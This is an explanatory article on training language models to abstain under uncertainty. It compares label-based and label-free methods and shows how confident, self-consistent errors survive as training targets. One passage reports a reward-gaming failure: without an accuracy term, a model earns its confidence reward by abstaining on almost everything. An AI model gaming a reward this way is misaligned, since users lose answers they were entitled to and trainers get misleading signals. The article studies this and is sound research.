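# Training language models to abstain from their own uncertainty, and the risk of entrenching confident errors

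## What is abstention training, and what would it mean to reinforce a blind spot?

Abstention training is the fine-tuning of a language model to decline questions that it would probably answer wrongly, usually with a reply such as "I don't know". A language model produces text one word-piece (a token) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples after the main training. Most abstention methods check the model's answers against an answer key to determine which questions it should decline. Label-free methods use a measure of the model's own uncertainty instead, which saves the expense of an answer key and allows training on questions whose answers nobody has collected. But when the model is wrong and shows no uncertainty, these methods train it to answer the question, with its wrong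 answer as the text to imitate.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. This problem partly begins in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a date that occurs once in the training text gives the model little to learn from. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this to derive a lower bound on such errors. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, a model that has just finished that stage should invent at least about a fifth of birthdays.

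Later training could correct the habit, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters of it wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

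Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses λ points. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Stating the penalty in the prompt has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested eleven frontier models with stated penalties of up to 100 points, and the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA's more obscure facts and found that abstention increased with the penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

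Training on the penalty works better. On the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, Mohamadi and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. As λ rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% of problems to 2.75%, and abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. The penalty has to be set carefully, because a still smaller model trained with λ = 20 learned to decline every question in a set of logic puzzles.

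### Learning to decline from an answer key

The best-known method, introduced by Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) in *R-Tuning*, uses rewritten training examples and no rewards. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) still uses it because it is widely adopted. The model first answers every training question once. If its answer matches the answer key, the question goes into a "certain" set, and otherwise into an "uncertain" one. Each question then gets a new target. In one version, every target keeps the true answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set. In the other, which is closer to what most people mean by abstention, an expression such as "The answer is unknown" replaces the answer to each uncertain question. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes these targets more probable.

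Judging the result requires both coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and the error rate among those answers, which several papers call selective risk or the hallucination rate. Zhang and colleagues applied the replacement version to LLaMA-7B on simple factual questions from the ParaRel dataset. Coverage was 44% and the error rate among answers was 14%, so across all the questions the model got 38% right, got 6% wrong and declined 56%. The same model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, on every answer, got 64% right and 36% wrong. Abstention therefore reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by 26.

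A model's accuracy on the questions it answers and the number of questions it answers don't mean much separately. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) imagine two models that are each right on 70% of the questions they answer, but one answers 2,500 questions and the other answers ten.

Using an answer key does not ensure a good balance between answering and abstaining. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-7B after the same training answered fewer than 10% of questions and got over half of those wrong. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on R-Tuning's targets before a round of reinforcement learning, and its share of right answers on mathematics problems fell from about 50% to 21%. They attribute the drop to the fine-tuning,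 after which around 60% of replies were "I don't know". A lucky guess can also pass for knowledge, since a single answer decides how a question is labelled. But a question the model gets wrong is labelled "I don't know" however confident the model was.

### Uncertainty signals

Without an answer key, training needs another way to separate the questions the model should answer from those it should abstain on. An uncertainty signal is a number, computed from the model alone, that should track how likely the model's answer is to be wrong.

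Mean token log-probability is the uncertainty signal that takes the least compute. It is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. Tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give −0.34, and values nearer zero mean more confidence. To compute entropy over sampled answers, the model answers the same question perhaps ten times with some randomness, and the entropy measures how widely the answers vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) develops semantic entropy, which is calculated the same way after grouping answers that share a meaning.

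P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The model reads a question and its own proposed answer, then judges whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to (A). Farquhar and colleagues used a stronger version that adds up to 20 examples already marked true or false and so, unlike the original, needs labels.

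A worked case makes semantic entropy concrete. Suppose a model, asked ten times for the capital of Australia, produces "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" twice, "Canberra is the capital" once, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. As strings these are five different answers with shares 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 1.47. To group them by meaning, a second model judges whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. The three phrasings of Canberra merge, and the group sizes become 7, 2 and 1:

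−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

With a cut-off of 1, the model would decline the question under entropy over strings and answer it under semantic entropy. If all ten samples had been "Sydney", the semantic entropy would be zero, the same as for ten samples of "Canberra", because the formula uses only the number of samples with each meaning, not whether the answer is correct.

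### Ranking and calibration

A useful signal puts right answers ahead of wrong ones. Take five answers in order of confidence, and suppose they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Lowering the cut-off lets them in one at a time:

| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly accepted answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
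| Error rate among answers | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |

Plotting the last row against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the area under this curve, AURC, on a finite set as the average of that row, which is 0.20 here. Lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected error rate when coverage is picked at random. An AURC value is hard to interpret without its bounds, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses to rescale it. Rejecting answers in arbitrary order gives a flat line at the overall error rate, so AURC is 0.40 in this example, while a perfect ordering of the same five answers gives 0.13. Even a perfect ordering cannot reach zero if the model makes any errors, because full coverage includes them all.

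AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ordering of confidence scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The five answers form six right-wrong pairs, and five of those pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.79 for semantic entropy, which means that semantic entropy still misorders roughly one pair in five.

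Calibration is a different property: how closely confidence matches accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and the same test applies to a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, and gives ten more at 60% confidence and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, and their average, 10 points, is the expected calibration error.

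Luo and colleagues stress that neither good calibration nor good ranking implies the other. A model that assigns 60% confidence to each of five answers, three of them right, has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help choose which questions to decline. A model that assigns 97% to 99% to the three right answers and 95% to 96% to the two wrong ones is badly overconfident, yet it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In abstention training, the ranking determines which questions fall on the same side of a cut-off, while calibration matters for choosing the cut-off without looking at any answers.

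### The blind spot

The training questions fall into four groups, depending on whether the model is confident and whether its answer is correct. "Confident" here means that the model's uncertainty signal falls on the answering side of the cut-off. The counts below are invented and assume 100 training questions.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 50: the model learns to give its right answer | 10: the model learns to give its wrong answer (the blind spot) |
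| Unsure | 12: the model learns to decline a question it had right | 28: the model learns to decline a question it had wrong |

An answer key divides this table by column, and an uncertainty signal divides it by row. The two classify 22 questions differently. Declining the twelve that the model answers correctly but with low confidence reduces coverage, which users can see. The other ten are confident errors, and they become pseudo-labels, which are targets that the model produced itself and that training treats as correct, so one in six of the answers the model learns from is false.

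The overall results would still look good. Before training, the model answers every question and gets 38% wrong. If it learns the split perfectly, it answers 60% of the questions and gets 17% of those wrong. The error rate among answers falls by more than half, but the model still makes all ten confident errors.

Kalai's birthday belongs in the lower right cell, because the model gave a different date on each of three tries. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and they built semantic entropy to detect them. They distinguish these from cases in which a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training text repeats a common misconception, and they do not expect their method to help there. Their results suggest that confabulations are a principal category of error, but do not establish how many errors fall in the upper right cell. That number also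 depends on the signal and the cut-off. For example, P(True) may be low for a wrong answer that all ten samples repeat, in which case the question is in the blind spot of semantic entropy but not of P(True).

### Preserved, deepened or spread

"Reinforcing" a blind spot can mean several things, and each requires different evidence. Gathering any of this evidence requires knowing the correct answers to the test questions, even when training didn't use correct answers.

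A confident error can persist if training never flags it. To measure this, an evaluator lists the questions that the model got confidently wrong before training and counts how many it still answers in the same wrong way afterwards. A high count shows that training failed to repair these errors, which could happen even if it had no effect on those questions. This is still a missed opportunity, because training with an answer key would have aimed to make the model abstain on them.

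Training deepens a blind spot if it makes the wrong answer more probable. To test for this, an evaluator compares the probability of that answer before and after training. Suppose a model was asked for the capital of Australia and said "Sydney" in eight samples out of ten and "Canberra" in two. Its semantic entropy was 0.50, so a strict cut-off would have caught the error. If all ten samples are "Sydney" after training, the entropy is zero and no cut-off can catch it. Fine-tuning may also concentrate a model's answers in general, including the right ones. A fair test therefore also measures questions the model confidently answered correctly, and includes a copy of the model that had the same amount of training on other targets.

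Confident errors spread if they appear on questions where there were none before. For example, a model trained to name Sydney as Australia's capital might start to place the country's parliament there too, even though it previously answered that question correctly or inconsistently. Evidence of spread would be questions outside the training set moving into the confident-and-wrong cell. Some will move by chance, because with only ten samples, resampling the unchanged model also shifts questions across the cut-off. The evaluator has to subtract the number expected to move by chance, and should also report how many questions left the cell in the same period.

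## How does a model learn to abstain without an answer key, and how well does it work?

Label-free abstention tuning works like R-Tuning, except that it uses a cut-off on an uncertainty signal, rather than an answer key, to split the training questions into uncertain and confident sets. Three recipes of this kind differ in the signal, the cut-off and the source of the confident answers. All three use a frozen signal, which the researchers compute once, before training.

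### Three recipes

The oldest method is R-Tuning-U, which Zhang and colleagues tested as a variant of R-Tuning. The model answers each training question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets the randomness of sampling), and the entropy of the answer strings measures its uncertainty. The half of the questions with higher entropy count as uncertain, however high or low those entropies are. As in one version of R-Tuning, every training target is the correct answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The split needs no answer key, but the targets do, so when the model is confidently wrong, training attaches "I am sure" to the correct answer rather than to the model's error.

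Zhang and colleagues compared this split with the one from the answer key using average precision, a score that is high when right answers rank above wrong ones by confidence. Across three models and four test sets, the uncertainty split scored higher in eight of twelve comparisons. It scored higher in all six on the ParaRel facts but lower in four of six on the MMLU exam, once by nearly five points.

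In October 2024, Tjandra and colleagues replaced the string entropy with semantic entropy and took the correct answers out of the targets. Their model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first gives one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to its most probable answer. This is the text it may later learn to repeat. It then gives ten more answers at a temperature of 1.0, from which the researchers compute SE(q), the semantic entropy of question q. With a cut-off τ, the target y is

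y = "I don't know the answer." if SE(q) > τ
y = the model's own low-temperature answer if SE(q) ≤ τ

and fine-tuning minimises the usual cross-entropy loss over all questions q and all tokens t of the target:

L = −Σ_q Σ_t log p(y_t | q, y_1 … y_(t−1))

This loss doesn't depend on whether a target is true. Suppose "Sydney" is a single token, the model gives it a probability of 0.8, and the question falls on the confident side. The answer then adds −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 to the loss, and training can reduce that only by raising the probability of "Sydney" toward 1.

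Tjandra and colleagues tried nine entropy cut-offs (τ), from 0.25 to 2.25. If one of ten sampled answers differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.33, so at τ = 0.25 the model answers only when all ten agree. Ten different answers give an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30, and a single matching pair lowers it to 2.16, so at τ = 2.25 the model declines only when no two answers agree. Even the strictest cut-off therefore keeps every unanimous wrong answer as a training target.

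Sampling and grouping cost far more than a single answer. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, do without both. Their signal-gated tuning takes the model's greedy answer, which consists of the most probable token at each step, and computes the mean log-probability of its m tokens:

s(q) = (1/m) Σ_i log p(t_i | q, t_1 … t_(i−1))

They rank the training questions by s(q) and assign the target "I'm not sure" to a chosen fraction with the lowest values. For the rest, the target is the model's own greedy answer. Like Tjandra and colleagues, they fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Neither recipe takes its targets from an answer key, so the model's confident errors become pseudo-labels that it is trained to reproduce.

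### Semantic entropy and the accuracy-engagement distance

Tjandra and colleagues score accuracy and coverage together, by a model's distance from an ideal one that answers everything correctly. If a model faces N questions, gets C right and I wrong and declines the rest, its accuracy-engagement distance (AED) is

AED = √[ (I² + (N − C)²) / (2N²) ]

A lower AED is better. A model scores 1 if it gets every question wrong and 0.71 if it declines every question. If a model never declines, N − C equals I, so its AED equals its error rate.

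The formula penalizes abstention heavily. In the ParaRel experiment described earlier, ordinary fine-tuning left LLaMA-7B with 36% wrong answers and no refusals, for an AED of 0.36. The abstaining version got 38% right and 6% wrong, which gives a worse AED of 0.44 even though it made one-sixth as many errors. Once a model declines many questions, N − C is much larger than I, so losing another right answer raises the AED more than avoiding a wrong one lowers it. A low AED is therefore fairly hard to achieve, though the measure reflects one particular view of how much a lost answer matters.

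Tjandra and colleagues took 2,500 questions from each of four datasets (general trivia, biomedicine, search queries, and questions about Wikipedia passages that the model wasn't shown), using 2,000 for training and 500 for validation. They asked for short answers in one setting and full sentences in the other. The table shows average AEDs when Llama-3-70B-Instruct grouped the answers by meaning.

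| | Untrained | R-Tuning (labels) | R-Tuning-U | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, same dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
| Long answers, other datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, other datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

The reported gain of "up to 30.1%" for long answers is the fall in AED from 0.521 with R-Tuning-U to 0.364 with the new method. The untrained model scored 0.380, so the new method improved on it by about 4%. Most of the 30.1% comes from fixing a defect in R-Tuning-U, which compares strings, and ten full sentences rarely match word for word even when they agree. Tjandra and colleagues also call the gain a reduction in hallucination rates, but AED counts lost right answers as well. For short answers, the reported 8.7% is a gain over R-Tuning with labels,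 which on average did no better than the untrained model.

Tuning with semantic entropy still does better than labelled tuning in all four rows, but the results depend heavily on the quality of the model that judges meaning. When the small language model DeBERTa grouped the long answers, the AED on the training dataset was 0.411, worse than with no training. The better result depends on a judge almost nine times the size of the model being trained. That judge isn't given the correct answers, but running it adds computation that a reader might not expect from the term "label-free".

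Gains also depend on how much the model doesn't know. On short trivia questions, tuning barely changed the AED, which was 0.250 for the untrained model and 0.251 for the tuned one. On the Wikipedia questions, tuning lowered it from 0.708 to 0.593. The untrained model got about 71% of those questions wrong and would have done about as well by declining them all.

### Six models and no detected difference

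Asaria and colleagues compared label-free and labelled tuning more directly, by changing only the rule that splits the questions. They trained six open models from the Llama and Qwen3 families, with one to eight billion parameters. They used 700 factual questions for development and 700 for testing, and no person, place or work appeared in both sets. Gemma 2 27B, from a third family, judged the responses so that no model graded answers from its own family.

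The signal ranked answers reasonably well before any training, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86. AUROC rose with model size in the Llama family, but the largest Qwen3 model had the lowest AUROC of the six models.

One control fine-tuned each model on its own answers to all questions, with no refusals. It shows what self-training does without abstention. The labelled version declined the questions that the untrained model had got wrong, and kept the model's own answer for the others. These are the error rates among answers, in per cent:

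| Model | Untrained | All own answers | Labelled abstention | Label-free abstention | Coverage, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 74.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 55.3 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 46.1 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 75.0 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 66.1 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 58.0 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19 |

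Both kinds of abstention training cut the error rate far more than self-training alone, which changed it only slightly and inconsistently. The 95% confidence intervals for the two kinds overlap for every model, and Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between them.

This does not show that the methods are equivalent, as Asaria and colleagues point out. Qwen3-1.7B answered only 56 of the 700 questions (8%), so its error rate of 28.6% has a margin of roughly twelve points either way. One method could have a considerable advantage that these results are too imprecise to reveal. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because each model had only one run per method. A proper test would fix in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, then show that the true difference is smaller.

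The coverages are also only roughly equal. The models trained with labels answered between about 15% and 50% of the questions. The two smaller Qwen3 models trained without labels answered 8% and 9%, which is at most about 60% as many as their labelled counterparts. A model that answers fewer, easier questions should make fewer errors per answer, so this gap makes the label-free method look better than it would at equal coverage.

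A second control gave the low-confidence questions extra weight in training but kept an answer as their target. The error rate did not change from its level before training. Asaria and colleagues infer that their method works through calibration and not by memorising facts. The control gives only limited support for this, because they ran it at an earlier stage, on 250 questions, with string matching in place of the judge. They also do not specify whether the extra weight went to correct answers or to the model's own answers. If it went to the model's own, the training offered no new facts to memorise and would not be expected to reduce errors.

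It is also unclear whether fine-tuning adds anything to the signal. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and withhold every answer whose log-probability falls below the cut-off. Asaria and colleagues prefer training to this option because the finished model then needs no external scorer. As further evidence, they report that AURC is 7% to 28% lower than for a model that doesn't select its answers, but they compute this from the frozen signal, so it measures the filter and not the tuned model. Zhang and colleagues did compare the two approaches. In all twelve cases, R-Tuning-U ranked answers better than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way whose confidence came from the agreement among ten samples at test time. However, R-Tuning-U's confidence score combined the probability of the answer with the probability of "I am sure", so it used two sources of information while the other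 model's score used one.

### A larger comparison does find a gap

In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an extra output that predicts, before the model answers, how likely it is to be right. They had about 560,000 training questions and did not teach the model to refuse. The label-free version of the output learned to predict how many of 20 sampled answers would agree with the greedy one, and the labelled version learned to predict how many would be correct.

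Averaged over five datasets, the label-free version reached an AUROC of 71.2% and the labelled one 86.2%, but the gap varied widely between datasets. On TriviaQA, one of the two sources of questions for Asaria and colleagues, the label-free version scored 86.2% and the labelled one 89.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the label-free version was barely better than chance at 54.4%, while the labelled one reached 84.0%.

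The amount of labelled data seems to explain part of the disagreement. When Ni and colleagues used only 1,000 labelled questions and no label-free training, the AUROC was 73.4%, hardly above the label-free result. Asaria and colleagues had 700 questions in their development set. An answer key of that size may add little to the information already in the model's own confidence. Lucky guesses may also make labelled tuning less effective by adding noise to the labels. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes needless refusals and remaining errors to such noise. The parity in the six-model study is therefore best read as parity with a small answer key on short factual questions. When Ni and colleagues added 1,000 labels after the label-free training, the AUROC rose to 84.4%, most of the way to the result with all the labels.

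### What the error rate hides

The error rates in the table look better than they would to someone using the model. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B is asked 1,000 questions, answers all of them before tuning, and keeps the same answer to every question it still answers afterward.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 555 | 445 | 0 |
| Label-free abstention | 318 | 62 | 620 |

The tuned model answers 380 questions and gets about 62 (16.4%) wrong. Its refusals avoid 383 wrong answers and lose 237 right ones, a ratio of 1.6 to 1.

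Whether this is a good trade depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, the untrained model scores 555 − 445λ and the tuned one 318 − 62λ. The tuned model scores higher when λ exceeds 237/383, or about 0.62. Under the usual benchmark scoring, which has no penalty, it scores much lower, 318 against 555. It would also do worse on accuracy-engagement distance, which rises from 0.445 to 0.48.

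Asaria and colleagues give two further figures that cannot describe these settings. The first is that 36% of all items are confidently wrong (the model answers them wrongly and the signal does not flag them), which is most of the 39% that remain wrong. At the coverages in the table, however, wrong answers make up only 2% to 7% of all questions, and five of the six models answer fewer than 36% of the questions. The second is about seven useful corrections for each abstention on a right answer. The same arithmetic as above gives 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 2 and 4 for the other models. Asaria and colleagues don't say which model or cut-off produced either figure. Both would make more sense at a looser cut-off, where the model declines only its least confident answers and most of its errors remain.

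So the blind spot's share of all questions depends heavily on the cut-off. A strict cut-off removes most errors by removing most answers, but it keeps the errors with the highest confidence, because the signal can flag an answer only by giving it a low probability. If the training questions resemble the test questions, about one in six of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B learned to repeat was wrong, as were nearly two in five for Llama-3.2-1B. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that their training keeps the model's wrong answers to such questions. They do not report whether those answers became more probable, so their results show that training preserved confident errors, but not whether it made the model more confident in them.

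### Labels at the cut-off

The uncertainty signal ranks the questions but doesn't set the cutoff for abstaining. Both studies that use the model's own answers as targets used labels to choose that cutoff.

For each entropy-based training setup, Tjandra and colleagues trained nine models, one per cut-off, and kept the cut-off with the lowest AED on the validation questions, which can only be computed by knowing which answers are right. Labelled R-Tuning has no cut-off to adjust, so it had only one attempt. The scores on the training dataset are also somewhat optimistic, because they were measured on the same validation questions used to choose the cut-off. Results on other datasets don't have this problem, and training with semantic entropy still lowers the AED there, from the untrained model's 0.425 to 0.406 for long answers and from 0.525 to 0.473 for short ones.

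Asaria and colleagues used labels less directly. They trained the labelled model, measured its coverage, and set the label-free cut-off to give about the same coverage. This is a sensible way to compare two methods, but someone with no labels has no labelled model to match, and the study gives no independent rule for choosing the fraction of questions to decline. The operating point in the table comes from a labelled method that they say abstains too much.

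R-Tuning-U avoids the problem by always selecting half of the questions for the model to answer. This rule needs no labels, but it suits few models. Qwen3-1.7B gets 24% of the questions right, so if it had to answer half of them, more than half of its answers would be wrong even with a perfect ranking. A recipe that trains on the model's own answers would then use mostly false pseudo-labels. A model that gets 90% right would have to decline at least 40 questions it could answer correctly out of every hundred.

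A well-calibrated signal would remove the difficulty, but entropy and mean log-probability are not probabilities of being right, and converting them into such probabilities normally takes some labelled examples. Labelling a few hundred questions takes much less work than labelling a training set. Still, these studies tested training with label-free targets and a cut-off that someone chose using labels.

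### Rewarding a model for matching its own agreement

A model trained to refuse on one kind of question can also refuse too often on others. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of the earlier methods on questions from ParaRel, which come from fixed templates. Semantic-entropy tuning reduced the share of right answers from 48.8% to 45.9% on ParaRel, but from 68.4% to 24.0% on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA share fell to 20.4% with R-Tuning-U and to 26.3% with R-Tuning, which uses an answer key, so the lack of an answer key does not explain the drop. Tjandra and colleagues saw no such drop between datasets, perhaps because their training questions were more varied.

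An and Xu propose using reinforcement learning to teach a model to abstain. The model answers each question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure", where "unsure" counts as abstaining. A small language model groups the ten answers by meaning. An answer earns a confidence reward of 1 if it is in a group of at least five and is labeled "sure", or if it is in a smaller group and is labeled "unsure". If seven answers are Canberra, two are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the Canberra answers earn the reward when labeled "sure" and the other three earn it when labeled "unsure". The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average reward more probable.

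Labels do enter this method, and with considerable weight. The total reward is

R = 1 × R_confidence + 4 × R_accuracy + 2 × R_format

where R_accuracy is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and R_format rewards the correct layout. An and Xu added the accuracy term to prevent the model from collecting the confidence reward with one uniform wrong answer. When they set its weight to zero in a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a different failure appeared: the model abstained on almost everything. Scattered wrong answers marked "unsure" earn the full confidence reward. A frozen signal gives no such opening. Here the groups come from the current model's samples at every step, so the model can change the very quantity that determines its reward.

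Llama's share of right answers on TriviaQA was 61.7% with the accuracy term, far above the 24.0% after semantic-entropy tuning. This is good evidence for the combined method, but it doesn't show what a model can learn from its own uncertainty alone.

The accuracy term also has no effect on a unanimous error. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so it learns only from differences within the group. If all ten answers are "Sydney", none earns the accuracy reward. Their rewards then differ only by whether they are marked "sure" or "unsure", and the confidence reward favours "sure". An and Xu remove questions with a semantic entropy below 1 before training, because they found that these questions make the model abstain too rarely. This filter keeps unanimous errors out of the initial training set, along with every question that the model answers consistently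 and correctly.

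## Which errors can a model's own uncertainty not see?

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it again cannot expose the mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. In their test, the model gives one greedy answer and 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and a second model judges which answers mean the same thing. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples agree with it, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

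The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.94 and 0.06, so all 15 samples are "Sydney" about 40% of the time. At a temperature of 1.0, which Tjandra and colleagues used, this happens only 4% of the time. A higher temperature would therefore make the samples disagree for some self-consistent errors, but not for those with a probability close to 1.

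### How common they are

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of the errors in larger models. The counts don't explain why. The same misconceptions may persist at every size, or a larger model may consistently repeat wrong answers that a smaller one gave only some of the time.

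Agreement among a model's samples is also a poor guide to accuracy in stronger models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. It was also slightly more accurate overall (52% against 48%), so GPT-4.1's higher agreement did not reflect greater knowledge.

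These errors also recurred. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though each had written their own prompt. The multiple-choice format probably inflates this figure, since four options leave little room for disagreement. When Ding shuffled the options, part of the agreement also proved to depend on their order. Reasoning before answering helped somewhat, cutting GPT-4.1-mini's error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

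GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. An exploratory check found similar overconfidence in three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but these also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

### What each signal detects

Tan and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate each of the two kinds of error from right answers, using equal numbers of each kind. They ran the tests on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets. They tested the signals that need no labels and also trained probes, small classifiers that predict whether an answer is right from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

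| Signal | Labels needed | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Mean token log-probability | no | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | no | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | yes | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | yes | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses on self-consistent errors largely by definition, since answers that don't vary have little or no entropy. Suppose the entropy is zero for all self-consistent errors and for a share f of the right answers. Each error then ties with those right answers and looks more confident than the other right answers, which gives an AUROC of f/2, or at most 0.5. A few measured values are slightly higher, presumably because new samples, or a new grouping by meaning, sometimes produce a little variation.

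The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those signals to fail. Log-probability does little better than chance. P(True), where the model judges its own finished answer, retains some information, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75 on trivia but only 0.53 to 0.66 on science questions. The probes do best, so the hidden states contain information about these errors that the samples lack. However, training the probes required answers already marked right or wrong, which a label-free method does not have.

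### From blind signal to false target

For abstention training, these numbers determine which false answers become targets. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 training questions correctly, makes inconsistent errors on 300 and makes self-consistent errors on 100. Suppose also that its samples are unanimous for 420 of the 600 correct answers. The strictest entropy cut-off, which keeps only unanimous answers, removes all the inconsistent errors and 180 correct answers. The model's own answer remains the target for the other 520 questions, and 100 of those targets (19%) are false.

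No cut-off on this signal can do better. A looser one lets inconsistent errors back in without removing any self-consistent ones. A tighter one removes only right answers, which raises the ratio of self-consistent errors to right answers from 100 in 600 to 100 in 420.

If a signal distinguishes self-consistent errors from right answers only at chance level, filtering by it leaves their ratio unchanged. For example, if log-probabilities had the same distribution for both, a cut-off that kept 70% of the right answers would also keep 70% of the self-consistent errors. The training set would shrink and most of the inconsistent errors would disappear, but there would still be one self-consistent error for every six right answers.

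### A stable preference for one wrong answer

Samples can agree on a wrong answer for two reasons. The model may have a fixed preference for that answer, so most independent samples give it. Or the samples in one batch may agree more than independent samples from a fixed preference would. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the agreement the fixed preference accounts for.

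They call a batch of 32 or 50 samples for one question a run, and consider only runs in which the most common answer is wrong. Their index, Γ, is

Γ = a / d, where d = (1 − p)/(C − 1)

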